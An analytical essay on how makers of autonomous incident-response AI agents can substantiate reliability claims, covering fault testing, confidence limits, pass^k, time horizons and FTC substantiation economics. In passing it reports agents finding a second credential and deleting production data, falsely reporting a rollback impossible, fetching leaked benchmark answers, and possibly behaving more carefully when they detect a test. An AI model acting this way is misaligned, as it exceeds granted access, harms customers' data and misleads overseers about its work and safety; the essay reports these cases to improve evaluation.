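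A vendor that tests an agent with realistic faults must record how the agent got round them, as well as whether it finished its task. Many of the faults in the Princeton study were temporary, such as timeouts and server errors, and an agent could often get past them by trying again. PocketOS's agent also persisted when it found that a credential did not match, but it did so by searching for another one and then deleting the production data. A test that checks only whether the agent finishes its task despite a fault could reward this behaviour.

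Most of the argument about the result will be over what counts as success. Suppose a vendor stages 1,000 incidents. The numbers below are invented, and each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What counts as success | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that it has fixed the problem | 985 | 98.5% |
| The problem has really gone and does not return within a day | 960 | 96.0% |
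| The repair causes no other damage | 954 | 95.4% |
| Nobody approves, corrects or finishes the work | 850 | 85.0% |

Only the last row matches the advertisement. The vendor could honestly advertise 95.4% if it added that an engineer helped with about one incident in nine. It should also list the damaging repairs individually, because an average can hide how bad they were. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation by severity, but the worst kind counts only four times as much as a minor one, so a deleted database could count the same as four misnamed files even though it would hurt a customer far more.

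For the last row, the vendor needs a log of every human action during the test, including approvals, hints, restarts and corrections by its own staff. Presto's "non-intervention" figures for its drive-through system left out the workers abroad who were typing the orders. The log should also record how long each person spent, because a one-second approval is different from an hour of repair work.

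If the vendor also claims that its agent "works like a senior engineer", it should compare the agent with senior engineers who have the same information and time. Judges should assess the repairs without knowing who or what made them. A customer's estimate of how long a repair would have taken without the agent is much weaker evidence. To avoid SafelyYou's problem, the vendor can also divide the incidents at random among three groups: the agent alone, engineers alone, and engineers with the agent. The difference between the last two groups is what the agent adds to a human team, but only the first group's results are evidence of what the agent can do without one.

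These results describe one version of the agent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that minor changes to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour, and that a model update can change its reliability in ways that a success rate doesn't capture. Repeating the full test after every small edit would be excessive, so a vendor might run a smaller set of incidents after each change and the full test whenever it replaces the model, adds a tool or widens the agent's permissions. The vendor should hide some incidents from its developers, or they will gradually tune the agent to the test.

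### Evidence that is weaker than it looks

A public benchmark is cheap and has the advantage that the vendor did not write the questions. But the answer key may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because a 2025 study had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. The agents' success rates rose significantly when the researchers removed the faulty tasks. Errors can therefore make an agent look worse than it is, and a vendor that advertises a score that is too low is unlikely to deceive anyone. But an agent can also learn to match a faulty key, which would make its score misleadingly high.

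Leaked answers are more likely to raise an agent's score than lower it. When the Princeton team audited its own set-up for GAIA, it found that a file within the agent's reach contained the correct answers. In many cases, agents had also gone straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers. The team cleaned up the file and blocked the sites. It also found mistakes that lowered scores, including a missing piece of software that made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. A vendor whose agent scores well has less reason to look for errors than these researchers, who had no product to sell.

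The team also had to correct its consistency formula, which had given a score of zero to any task where an agent's results differed at all between runs. Outsiders spotted the mistake because the method was public. Such mistakes are a practical reason to keep full records, as the FTC required of both Firestone and IntelliVision. A vendor that has kept every result, and not just the headline figure, can recalculate that figure when someone finds a flaw in the method, instead of having to withdraw the claim or repeat the tests.

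Customer surveys can support claims about what customers think, such as "nine in ten customers would recommend our agent", if the vendor asked a fair sample. They are poor evidence of a failure rate, because customers may not notice a bad repair for weeks, and those who lost their data may have cancelled before the survey went out.

An agent's own reports deserve even less trust. In the Princeton study, most models' confidence ratings on the airline tasks were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, although the newest Claude models did somewhat better. Replit's agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Scorers should check the system the agent worked on, as τ-bench does by comparing the final state of the airline's database with the correct one.

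An agent can reach the correct final state by unsafe means. An airline agent might change the right booking without first checking the caller's identity, which does no harm if the caller is the passenger. Similarly, an incident-response agent might make a successful repair with a credential it should never have used. A vendor that wants to say "safely" therefore has to examine the agent's actions as well as the outcome.

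Finally, an agent may recognise that it is in a test. The Princeton team found that the names of the folders holding GAIA's files included the benchmark's name. Apart from agents that looked up the answers, the team doesn't report that this changed how agents behaved. But an agent that recognises a test could plausibly take more care than it would at a customer's company, and the test would then overstate its safety. A vendor can remove obvious clues, use realistic names and traffic, and check whether the agent's notes mention being tested. It can also compare test results with records from live use. If the agent asks permission before every deletion in the test but not in live use, the test is very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

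### "No laboratory can copy every customer's system"

A vendor could reply that this requirement is impossible to meet because its customers have different software, permissions and habits, and their systems change every week. No test, however large, could cover every forgotten access token or strange configuration that could cause a disaster.

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to apply to agents because people disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list everything an agent will encounter, and the conditions keep changing. They therefore offer their scores as a working set of measures, and recommend that companies using agents also build tests for their own circumstances.

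The reply is a good objection to requiring vendors to test every possible system before they advertise. But it does not help a vendor that has already claimed a 99.9% rate for production incidents. If nobody can measure a rate that holds for all customers, the vendor cannot have measured one and should not advertise as though it had. Firestone could not have tested every road in America either, but Brenner's five surfaces were a workable compromise. An agent vendor could similarly test a few common types of system, a range of permissions and the most dangerous known traps.

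Records from live use can fill part of the gap. SafelyYou counted what happened in the care communities it served, and NAD accepted the narrower claims. An agent vendor could do the same with its customers' consent, though customers who agree to share records may have unusually well-organized systems. Many will also have kept human approval switched on, so their records won't show what the agent does alone. Laboratory tests can show this, but only on systems that the vendor thought to build. A vendor would do best to have both kinds of evidence, and to investigate if they disagree.

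A company can also introduce its agent to a new customer in stages. At first the agent only proposes repairs, and engineers compare its proposals with what they would have done. This reveals mistakes safely and uses the customer's real incidents. However, this stage can't show how the agent would react if its repair made things worse, so it is better evidence for a claim about diagnosis than for one about autonomy.

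With evidence of this kind, a vendor could write, "In tests on four common types of system, our agent fixed 85% of incidents without help. Serious failures occurred, and we publish them." That claim would attract fewer clicks, but a buyer could compare the tested systems with their own and decide whether to keep an engineer on call.

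## How many trials does a reliability figure need?

To support a claim of 99.9% reliability, a vendor with a realistic test needs to run about 3,000 incidents through it if the agent never fails, and more if it does. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the agent doesn't change and that the test incidents resemble the ones customers have.

### How many clean runs 99.9% takes

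Suppose an agent fails at some true rate q, which nobody knows. It succeeds on any one run with probability 1 − q, and on n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. A vendor that sees n successes and no failures can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. Scientists usually take this to mean a chance below 5%. The highest failure rate that the vendor can't rule out is therefore the solution to

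(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. It is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After ten runs without a failure, the limit is 26%, so an agent that fails a quarter of the time could plausibly have produced them. After a trial month with 50 incidents handled without a failure, it is still 5.8%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a standard formula for measurement error gives an error of zero when every run succeeds, although that doesn't establish that the agent will always succeed.

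The table gives the number of runs needed to put the 95% limit at or below the failure rate that each claim allows.

| Claimed success rate | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

A vendor might test an agent on 1,000 incidents, see one failure and advertise 99.9% reliability. That figure is accurate for the test, but the agent's true failure rate could be as high as 0.47%, nearly five times the 0.1% that the advertisement implies. "Resolved 999 of 1,000 test incidents" would be a safer claim than "resolves 99.9% of production incidents".

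The test is also hard for honest vendors to pass. An agent that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, while one that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance. To be likely to pass, an agent therefore has to be much more reliable than the vendor claims.

The vendor should fix the number of runs in advance. If it plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,740, an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Restarting after every failure is much worse, because the same agent would produce a clean set of 3,000 after about 20 attempts on average.

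The 95% confidence level is a scientific convention, and the FTC's orders against AI companies don't specify a confidence level. A vendor could argue for 90%, which would reduce the 3,000 clean runs to about 2,300. The argument that 3,000 runs would cost too much is weaker. If an engineer needs ten minutes to judge each repair, 3,000 repairs take 500 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year.

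### Why one success says little about the next hundred

Even a small failure rate adds up over many tasks. An agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a failure. At 99.9%, that chance rises to about 90%, but a customer whose agent handles 50 incidents a month would still have about a 45% chance of at least one failure in a year.

The same arithmetic applies within a task. Suppose a repair takes 30 actions and any mistake ruins it. To succeed on 99.9% of repairs, the agent would have to get each action right about 99.997% of the time. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the real requirement is less strict.

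*τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the customer-service benchmark of that name, proposed measuring this kind of consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is useful if someone can pick out a successful attempt, but an agent repairing a live database may get only one try.

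It is tempting to calculate pass^k by raising the average success rate to the power k. This is correct only if every task is equally difficult for the agent. Consider two agents that both succeed 90% of the time:

| Agent | Success on individual tasks | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every task | 59% |
| B | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

Agent B has the higher pass^5 because its failures all fall on the same tasks. Raising each task's success rate to a power and then averaging gives a result at least as large as raising the average success rate to that power. For two attempts, the difference is exactly the variance of the success rates across tasks. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), a test of whether agents could reproduce published research, an agent succeeded on 22.2% of the hardest tasks. Cubing that figure gives 1.1%, but the agent's measured pass^3 was 8.9%.

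Agent B's failures are easier to work around, but it would be useless to a customer whose incidents are mostly of the tenth kind. The customer could not have predicted this from either the average success rate or pass^5.

Estimating pass^k takes several runs of each task. The estimate for a task is the share of all possible sets of k runs, drawn from those runs, in which every run succeeded. With five successes in six runs and k = 4, five of the 15 possible sets contain no failure, so the estimate is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 48%. This shortcut is too high on average, though the gap shrinks with more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents on business workflows, used 20 runs for each of 507 tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many studies give only the single-attempt rate, too often from one run.

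### A test of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers estimated the chance that it would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in all.

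The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 tries at a question had to be right, they averaged 86%. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have scored about 70%, so they must have clustered on certain questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

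Small differences between models on a single attempt also grew over repeated attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one attempt and by 29.4 points when it had to be right every time. Some of that gap came from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures.

When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family of four versions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. This is the most worrying result for someone trying out a product, because a buyer who tested one version would often have missed the failure.

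The exam shows that even the newest models can have a success rate in the high nineties but much lower consistency. It is weak evidence about the failure rate of any agent, though. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some earlier model had already got wrong, which makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. They also gave the models no tools, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, which matter little to an agent that works with logs and commands. Individual volunteers made mistakes too, answering 91% of the original questions correctly even though the researchers had already removed those that people found hard.

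### Why a time horizon is not a reliability guarantee

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes their "time horizons", which a vendor could easily misuse in an advertisement. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the figure now doubles about every 3.6 months.

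This is very fast progress, but "our agent works on its own for 27 hours" would misstate it. The 27 hours is how long the tasks would take a person, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. More importantly, the model would fail about half of tasks that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

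The horizon shrinks quickly if the model has to succeed more often. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Around the same time, METR's horizon for the most advanced model at 80% success was about an hour and ten minutes.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says measuring one would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks, since one impossible task in a hundred would hold a perfect agent to 99%. METR normally runs each task six times, and six successful runs of a single task are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, which is plausible, but a vendor can't use that trend to establish the reliability of today's product.

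The length of a task is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but barely changed the doubling time. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what one model can do.

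Data from real work may give much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work. The comparison is rough because it converts scores from other benchmarks into METR's units. Still, a vendor that relied on a published horizon instead of testing its own product could misjudge that product's horizon by a large factor.

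### When the assumptions fail

Suppose a vendor reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 100 incidents 30 times each. If the agent's success depends entirely on the incident, like agent B's, the repeats add nothing, so the vendor has only 100 trials and its upper limit is about 3% instead of 0.1%. Actual agents fall somewhere between this case and fully independent runs. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A vendor should therefore spend most of its budget on new incidents, with enough repeats to measure consistency.

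Runs can also affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formula for pass^k is valid only if earlier attempts leave the outside system unchanged. If the agent adds a missing database index on its first run and nobody removes it, the next 29 runs are easier. The vendor can prevent this by restoring the whole system, including the agent's own notes, before each run.

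In live use, failures may happen together because customers share a cloud provider and an agent version. In the extreme case, an agent with a 99% success rate that handles 100 tasks a day would complete every task for 99 days and fail all 100 on the next. The average would be the same if failures were independent, but there would be about one a day. With 100 failures in one day, the vendor's support staff might be too busy to help some customers.

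The calculation also assumes that the vendor tests one unchanging product. If the vendor spreads 3,000 clean runs evenly over three versions, only 1,000 are of the version on sale, and the upper limit on that version's failure rate is 0.3%. The vendor could pool the results if it had good evidence that the updates didn't affect reliability, but a few clean runs after each update wouldn't show that.

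More runs can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks, as with Firestone's braking test. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The same agents would score 74% overall on a test with nine checks for every coding task, and 30% if those proportions were reversed.

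The research group Epoch AI instead tried six models on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it would expect of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Failures too rare to test for

A vendor that promises safety needs a separate limit for severe failures, and 3,000 clean runs are far too few because they are compatible with one severe failure per 1,000 incidents. At that rate, a customer with 600 incidents a year would have about a 45% chance of at least one severe failure each year. To show that this chance is below 1%, the vendor would need about 179,000 runs without a severe failure.

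Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as aircraft controls, where the required failure rate can be as low as one per billion hours. By the rule of 3/n, supporting that figure would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one test system, or 340 years on a thousand running at once.

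Butler and Finelli also rejected some apparent shortcuts, including having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and a test that could prove independence at such low failure rates would be impossibly long. An agent vendor faces the same problem if it uses a second AI model to check the first one's commands. The checker may well prevent accidents, but the vendor can't just multiply the two failure rates, especially if both models come from the same developer and misread the same misleading database name.

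Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a clean record should change someone's beliefs. An observer with no strong opinion beforehand should give a system that has run for a certain time without failing only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. An agent that has handled 3,000 incidents without failing would therefore have about a 50% chance of getting through the next 3,000. Anyone much more confident must be relying on other evidence, such as how the system was designed. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence useful but too weak to justify claims of extremely low failure rates.

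Agent vendors have an easier task in one respect, because few customers need a failure rate of one in a billion and a vendor can run many simulated incidents at once. For a large company, 179,000 runs may be expensive but possible, particularly if software can automatically check for missing data. It is harder to make the simulations include whatever will cause the next disaster.

### What records, staged release and permissions can add

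Operating records contain hazards that nobody thought to simulate, and they can be large. Microsoft has counted over 35,000 incidents. If a record of that size covered every attempt by one version and contained no severe failure, it would support an upper limit of about one severe failure in 11,700 attempts. That limit is much lower than a typical laboratory test could support, but the record would still be smaller than the 179,000 runs above.

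Vendors rarely have such a tidy record, partly because engineers may have stopped the most dangerous actions before they ran. The vendor should therefore log each blocked or reversed action as a near miss. Otherwise, if an engineer stopped an agent from deleting live data 40 times, the agent would appear to have a perfect safety record even though it should not work without the engineer.

In a staged release, the vendor gives a new version to a few customers first, then gradually to more. This catches common faults early and limits how many customers they hurt, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If a new version causes a severe failure once in 1,000 incidents, a first stage of 300 incidents has only a 26% chance of revealing it. A staged release is therefore better for reducing harm than for proving a low failure rate.

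Limits on permissions can make some failures impossible instead of merely rare. If an agent's credential does not allow deletion, the vendor has to show that the database refuses the command, instead of estimating how often the agent would delete something with that credential. Engineers can check this by inspecting the settings and trying every kind of deletion. Separate backups and a delay before deletion takes effect also help, because they let the customer recover even if the agent does the wrong thing.

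These limits have to cover every route to the data. PocketOS's agent found a second credential when the first did not work, so restricting only the one it was supposed to use would not have been enough. An agent that can't delete a table may still be able to overwrite its contents or direct customers to an empty copy.

A vendor can support the claim "our agent cannot delete your backups" with a modest number of well-chosen checks, if no credential the agent could find would let it reach the backups. The less reassuring claim "our agent almost never deletes your backups" would take hundreds of thousands of trials to support.

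## Does a duty to substantiate make sellers test more and claim less?

A vendor that would need 3,000 clean runs to support "99.9%" can pay for the runs, make a more modest claim, make no claim, or advertise the figure without proof. The last option is illegal, but vendors will still take it if testing costs enough and regulators seldom check. Economists, including some at the FTC, have studied this problem since the early 1980s. Their theory supports the duty to substantiate, with qualifications. The evidence from the 1970s shows the costs that the FTC imposed on advertisers more clearly than it shows whether advertising became more accurate.

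### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that good sellers will reveal their quality without any legal duty. Suppose agents' success rates are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, every vendor knows its own rate and can prove it, and buyers pay more for a higher rate. If no vendor publishes its rate, buyers assume the average, 90%. Vendors above 90% can then charge more by publishing. Once they do, buyers know that the remaining vendors' rates lie between 80% and 90% and assume 85%, so vendors above 85% publish too. This continues until every vendor except the worst has published, and buyers can infer the worst vendor's rate because it hasn't.

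The argument holds only if sellers know how good their products are. Golding, then an FTC economist, dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (1982). In his version, some tests are inconclusive, and a seller with a bad result can pretend its test was too. Outsiders can rarely prove otherwise. If a share p of sellers truly don't know their quality, those that know theirs is in the bottom √p/(1 + √p) of the range don't disclose it.

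If a quarter of vendors don't know their rate, that fraction is one third, so every vendor that knows its rate is below about 87% says nothing. Half of all vendors are then silent, and half of the silent ones don't know their rate. Even if only 1% of vendors don't know their rate, those that know they are in the bottom 9% of the range can pass for them by staying silent.

Agent vendors have a good excuse for not knowing their resolution rate, since measuring it reliably takes thousands of runs and the result may be out of date after the next update. Other conditions fail as well. A vendor that knows its rate can't easily prove it to a buyer, because the vendor chose the test incidents and decided what counted as resolved. The same agent may also do well on one customer's systems and badly on another's, so there may be no single rate to disclose. Buyers also have to treat silence as a bad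 sign, which is difficult when most of the vendors they are considering disclose no rate.

Golding also let sellers decide whether to pay for a test. All of them test if it costs less than an eighth of the difference in value between the best and worst products, and none do if it costs more than half that difference. At costs in between, either outcome is possible. If everyone else tests, buyers assume an untested product is the worst kind, so each seller has to test too. A seller gains much less from testing when nobody else does, because buyers don't then hold the lack of a test against a product. The agent market could plausibly be stuck with no one testing, even if every vendor would test once its rivals did.

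If sellers can't change the quality of their products and buyers don't mind risk, a test only moves money from sellers with bad results to sellers with good ones, and in Golding's model sellers often test too much. The case for requiring tests is stronger when sellers can improve what they sell. In a scaled-up version of one of Golding's examples, a better design would make an agent worth $16,000 more to a customer and cost the vendor $1,000, while a test would cost $13,000. Buyers will pay for the improvement only if a test reveals it. Because a quarter of tests are inconclusive, the vendor expects to recover only $12,000 of the $14,000 it would spend on both, so it neither improves the agent nor tests it.

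If the law makes every vendor test, the vendor has to pay for the test anyway, so spending the extra $1,000 on the design becomes worthwhile, and society gains $2,000. But if the test cost $16,000, the same law would leave society $1,000 worse off.

### Why a seller may prefer not to know

A duty to substantiate is milder than a rule that everyone must test, because a seller can avoid the test by not making the claim. Corts (2013), in *Prohibitions on False and Unsubstantiated Claims*, compared this duty with a ban on false claims. In his model, each seller has a private estimate of how likely its product is to be good and can pay to find out whether it is. He concluded that, in many circumstances, a duty to test first gives buyers better information than a ban on false claims alone, and leaves society better off. In an earlier version, *Inducing Information Provision through Competition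 Policy*, Corts (2009) also found that the duty adds something even when false claims are already illegal.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Three vendors are each considering whether to claim that their agent resolves 99.9% of incidents. The claim would add $1 million to a vendor's profit, and a test to settle whether it is true would cost $300,000. The expected penalty for a false claim is $1.1 million, after allowing for the chance that nobody catches it. A vendor that knew its claim was false would therefore expect to lose $100,000 by making it, so the ban deters deliberate lies.

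It doesn't deter guesses. Let g be the chance that the claim is true, G the profit from making it, c the cost of the test and F the expected penalty for a false claim. A vendor that advertises without testing expects to earn G − (1 − g)F. One that tests first, and advertises only if the agent passes, expects gG − c. Not testing is the better choice whenever

F < G + c/(1 − g).

For a vendor with an even chance of being right, the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 million before testing paid. Now suppose the law adds an expected penalty of $400,000 for any untested claim, whether or not it is true:

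| Chance that the claim is true | Profit from claiming untested, if the law bans only falsehood | Profit from claiming untested, if the law also requires evidence | Profit from testing first | Best choice if the law requires evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $890,000 | $490,000 | $600,000 | Test |
| 50% | $450,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | Test |
| 20% | $120,000 | −$280,000 | −$100,000 | Say nothing |

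If the law bans only false claims, all three vendors advertise without testing, including the one whose claim is probably false, and buyers can't tell them apart. If the law also requires evidence, two of the vendors test and the third makes no claim, so buyers see only claims that have passed a test.

The result depends on the size of the extra penalty. An extra penalty of $50,000 wouldn't change any of the three vendors' decisions. Air AI would pay only that much under its proposed order, and a start-up with no money can't pay a large penalty whatever the law allows. A moderate penalty does deter more under a duty to substantiate, because test records are easier to check than a success rate, so the FTC can catch a larger share of untested claims than of false ones. The example also assumes an honest test. A vendor that could satisfy the law with an easy $10,000 test would buy that instead.

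In a later paper, *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*, Corts (2014) considered a regulator that can punish only claims that turn out to be false. He showed that society can be better off if sellers with good reason for confidence make "speculative claims" without paying to test them. The best penalty is then limited, and the regulator accepts that some claims will be false.

If the law requires no evidence but the expected penalty for a false claim is $2 million, then of the three vendors, the one with a 90% chance of being right advertises without testing, the one with an even chance tests first, and the doubtful one makes no claim. Society saves one $300,000 test and accepts a 10% risk that the confident vendor is wrong. A penalty above $4 million would make that vendor test as well. Whether the saving is worth the risk depends on what happens to customers if the claim is false.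 The saving might be worth it for a claim about how quickly an agent summarises an alert, but hardly for a claim that it never deletes live data.

### What FTC enforcement did to advertisers

In 1981, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the first well-known measurement of whether FTC cases hurt advertisers. This was uncertain because the agency usually just ordered a company to stop. He compared the share prices of accused companies with the wider market in 23 cases between 1960 and 1975. The companies lost an average of 3.1% of their value in the two months around a complaint, according to a review of his working paper in the Cato Institute's *New Light on New-Issue Regulation*. Peltzman called the size and speed of the loss "amazing".

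Peltzman found much less evidence of an effect on what consumers bought. If an advertisement had fooled people into trying a product, a larger share of its customers should have been repeat buyers once the advertisement stopped. He saw a strong but temporary increase in that share for four products, including Hawaiian Punch, and weak or slow changes for most of the others. Pepsodent toothpaste lost market share even though its maker won the case. He warned that his data didn't clearly show which advertisements had been false, so the study can't establish that the FTC's cases helped consumers.

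*Regulation of Advertising* (Mathios and Plummer, 1988), a report by FTC economists, covered more than 150 cases from 1962 to 1985, including some from NAD and the courts. Companies that fought the FTC lost 1.2% of their value in the three days around a complaint, 1.8% around a judge's unfavourable decision and 1.9% around a final order. Companies whose cases the FTC eventually dismissed had also lost value earlier in the process, and the dismissal did not bring a significant gain. This is a drawback of enforcement, because fear of a case may discourage a company from advertising something true.

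NAD decisions caused no significant loss, and neither did the announcement of a settlement with the FTC. Mathios and Plummer cautioned that investors might have learned of the trouble earlier. *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough* (Higgins and McChesney, 2003) examined one such settlement. The FTC had objected to a television advertisement in which children dressed as neurons danced after a child ate a slice of Wonder Bread. The bakery had already dropped the advertisement because it wasn't working, and the settlement had no measurable effect on its shares. Higgins and McChesney offered a different explanation, arguing that the disputed message had never influenced buyers. They had worked as consultants to the bakery, but their result is consistent with Mathios and Plummer's larger study.

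These findings suggest that the FTC's recent AI cases may have been a weak deterrent, since DoNotPay, Workado, Evolv and the others settled. The findings are less informative about the duty to substantiate, because neither Peltzman nor Mathios and Plummer separated cases about unsupported claims from cases about false ones, as Higgins and McChesney point out. A fall in a company's share price also doesn't show whether the company ran more tests afterwards.

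### Did advertising become more believable?

In *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, Sauer and Leffler (1990) looked for market-wide effects of the substantiation requirement the FTC adopted in the early 1970s. They studied changes in how heavily companies advertised, which media they used, the wealth of media businesses and how new entrants fared. It makes sense to study new entrants because a company without a reputation has the most to gain if people believe advertisements. Sauer and Leffler concluded that advertising had probably become more credible.

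Sauer and Leffler's study is the best evidence in the duty's favour, but it is indirect. They inferred credibility from how businesses behaved and did not check whether individual claims were true. The FTC also enforced the law more vigorously in the same years, so they can't separate the effect of the new rule from that of the extra cases.

The same two economists had earlier published more discouraging figures in a chapter of the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984). They used NAD's decisions as a rough independent measure of how common bad claims were. NAD judged 132 advertisements unacceptable from 1973 to 1975, 143 from 1976 to 1978 and 138 from 1979 to 1981. Over the same period, the FTC's substantiation cases peaked and then almost stopped. If enforcement had strongly affected the number of unsupported claims, NAD's count should have risen as the FTC brought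 fewer cases. But the count may have stayed steady because NAD only had enough staff to deal with about that many bad advertisements, however many there were.

Sellers can also respond by changing how they make a claim. Preston (1987), in *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising*, sorted decades of FTC orders by the kind of proof that the advertisements had offered. In an early case, a television commercial appeared to show shaving cream helping a razor shave sandpaper, but the "sandpaper" was loose sand on plexiglass. As the FTC banned such fake demonstrations, advertisers began citing tests that viewers couldn't see, and then making claims that only implied scientific support. The FTC responded to each change and raised its standards for tests considerably.

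Preston studied advertisements that the FTC had challenged, which may differ from other advertisements. Still, a duty to substantiate clearly gives sellers a reason to make vaguer claims. An agent vendor that can't support "99.9%" reliability may switch to "enterprise-grade reliability", which needs no proof if regulators treat it as puffery. The vendor would then claim less without testing more, and buyers would learn nothing new about how reliable the agent is.

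### The cereal that nobody had tested in a trial

A strict duty can also suppress claims that are true and useful. The usual example is Kellogg's 1984 campaign for All-Bran, which said the cereal might reduce the risk of certain cancers. Abbott (2014), in *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, says Kellogg relied mainly on studies comparing groups of people with different diets, not on clinical trials. The FDA threatened to seize All-Bran as an unapproved drug, but backed down after the FTC and the National Cancer Institute defended the company.

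An FTC staff report by Pauline Ippolito and Alan Mathios, which Abbott cites, found that Kellogg's rivals then began to advertise the fibre in their own products and its link to cancer risk. Other health claims followed. Claims about diet and heart disease grew from under 2% of advertising in 1984 to over 8% in 1989, and people's fat consumption fell faster after 1985 than before. Abbott argues that none of this would have happened if the FTC had demanded two clinical trials, as it has in some later food cases.

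Abbott's main point seems right, although he was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, and other health advice probably contributed to the change in diets. Rubin (1997), in *Information Regulation (Incl. Regulation of Advertising)*, a survey of the economic research, likewise concluded that regulators should not restrict truthful advertising. A duty to substantiate restricts truthful advertising when a true claim is too expensive to prove.

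The cereal case is a weaker argument for relaxing the duty when the product is an agent. If the science had been wrong, people would have eaten more bran for no reason, whereas an engineer who wrongly believes that an agent needs no supervision may lose a database. Kellogg also had some evidence, and a respected outside body agreed with it. Tolerating weakly supported claims has drawbacks even for cereal. In 2009 the FTC made Kellogg stop advertising that Frosted Mini-Wheats were clinically shown to improve children's attentiveness by nearly 20%.

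The All-Bran case is more relevant to modest claims about agents. A vendor may have good but incomplete evidence that its agent finds the cause of an incident faster than engineers do. It should probably be free to say so if it states the limits of that evidence. If it couldn't make the claim, customers might never hear of a useful product, and rivals would have less reason to compete on speed.

### How far this carries over to agents

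The companies in these studies sold toothpaste, margarine and bread, which stay much the same for years, so one good test could support a long campaign. An agent may change every few weeks. If the vendors in the example had to repeat their $300,000 test after every monthly update, each would spend $3.6 million a year to earn $1 million from the claim, so none of them would test. At the penalties in the example, the vendors with a 90% and a 50% chance of being right would advertise untested instead. The expected penalty for an untested claim would have to exceed $890,000 to stop them both, and they would then drop the claim instead of running the tests that the duty is meant to encourage. A vendor could keep testing affordable by running cheaper checks between full tests, or by advertising a result for a named version and date.

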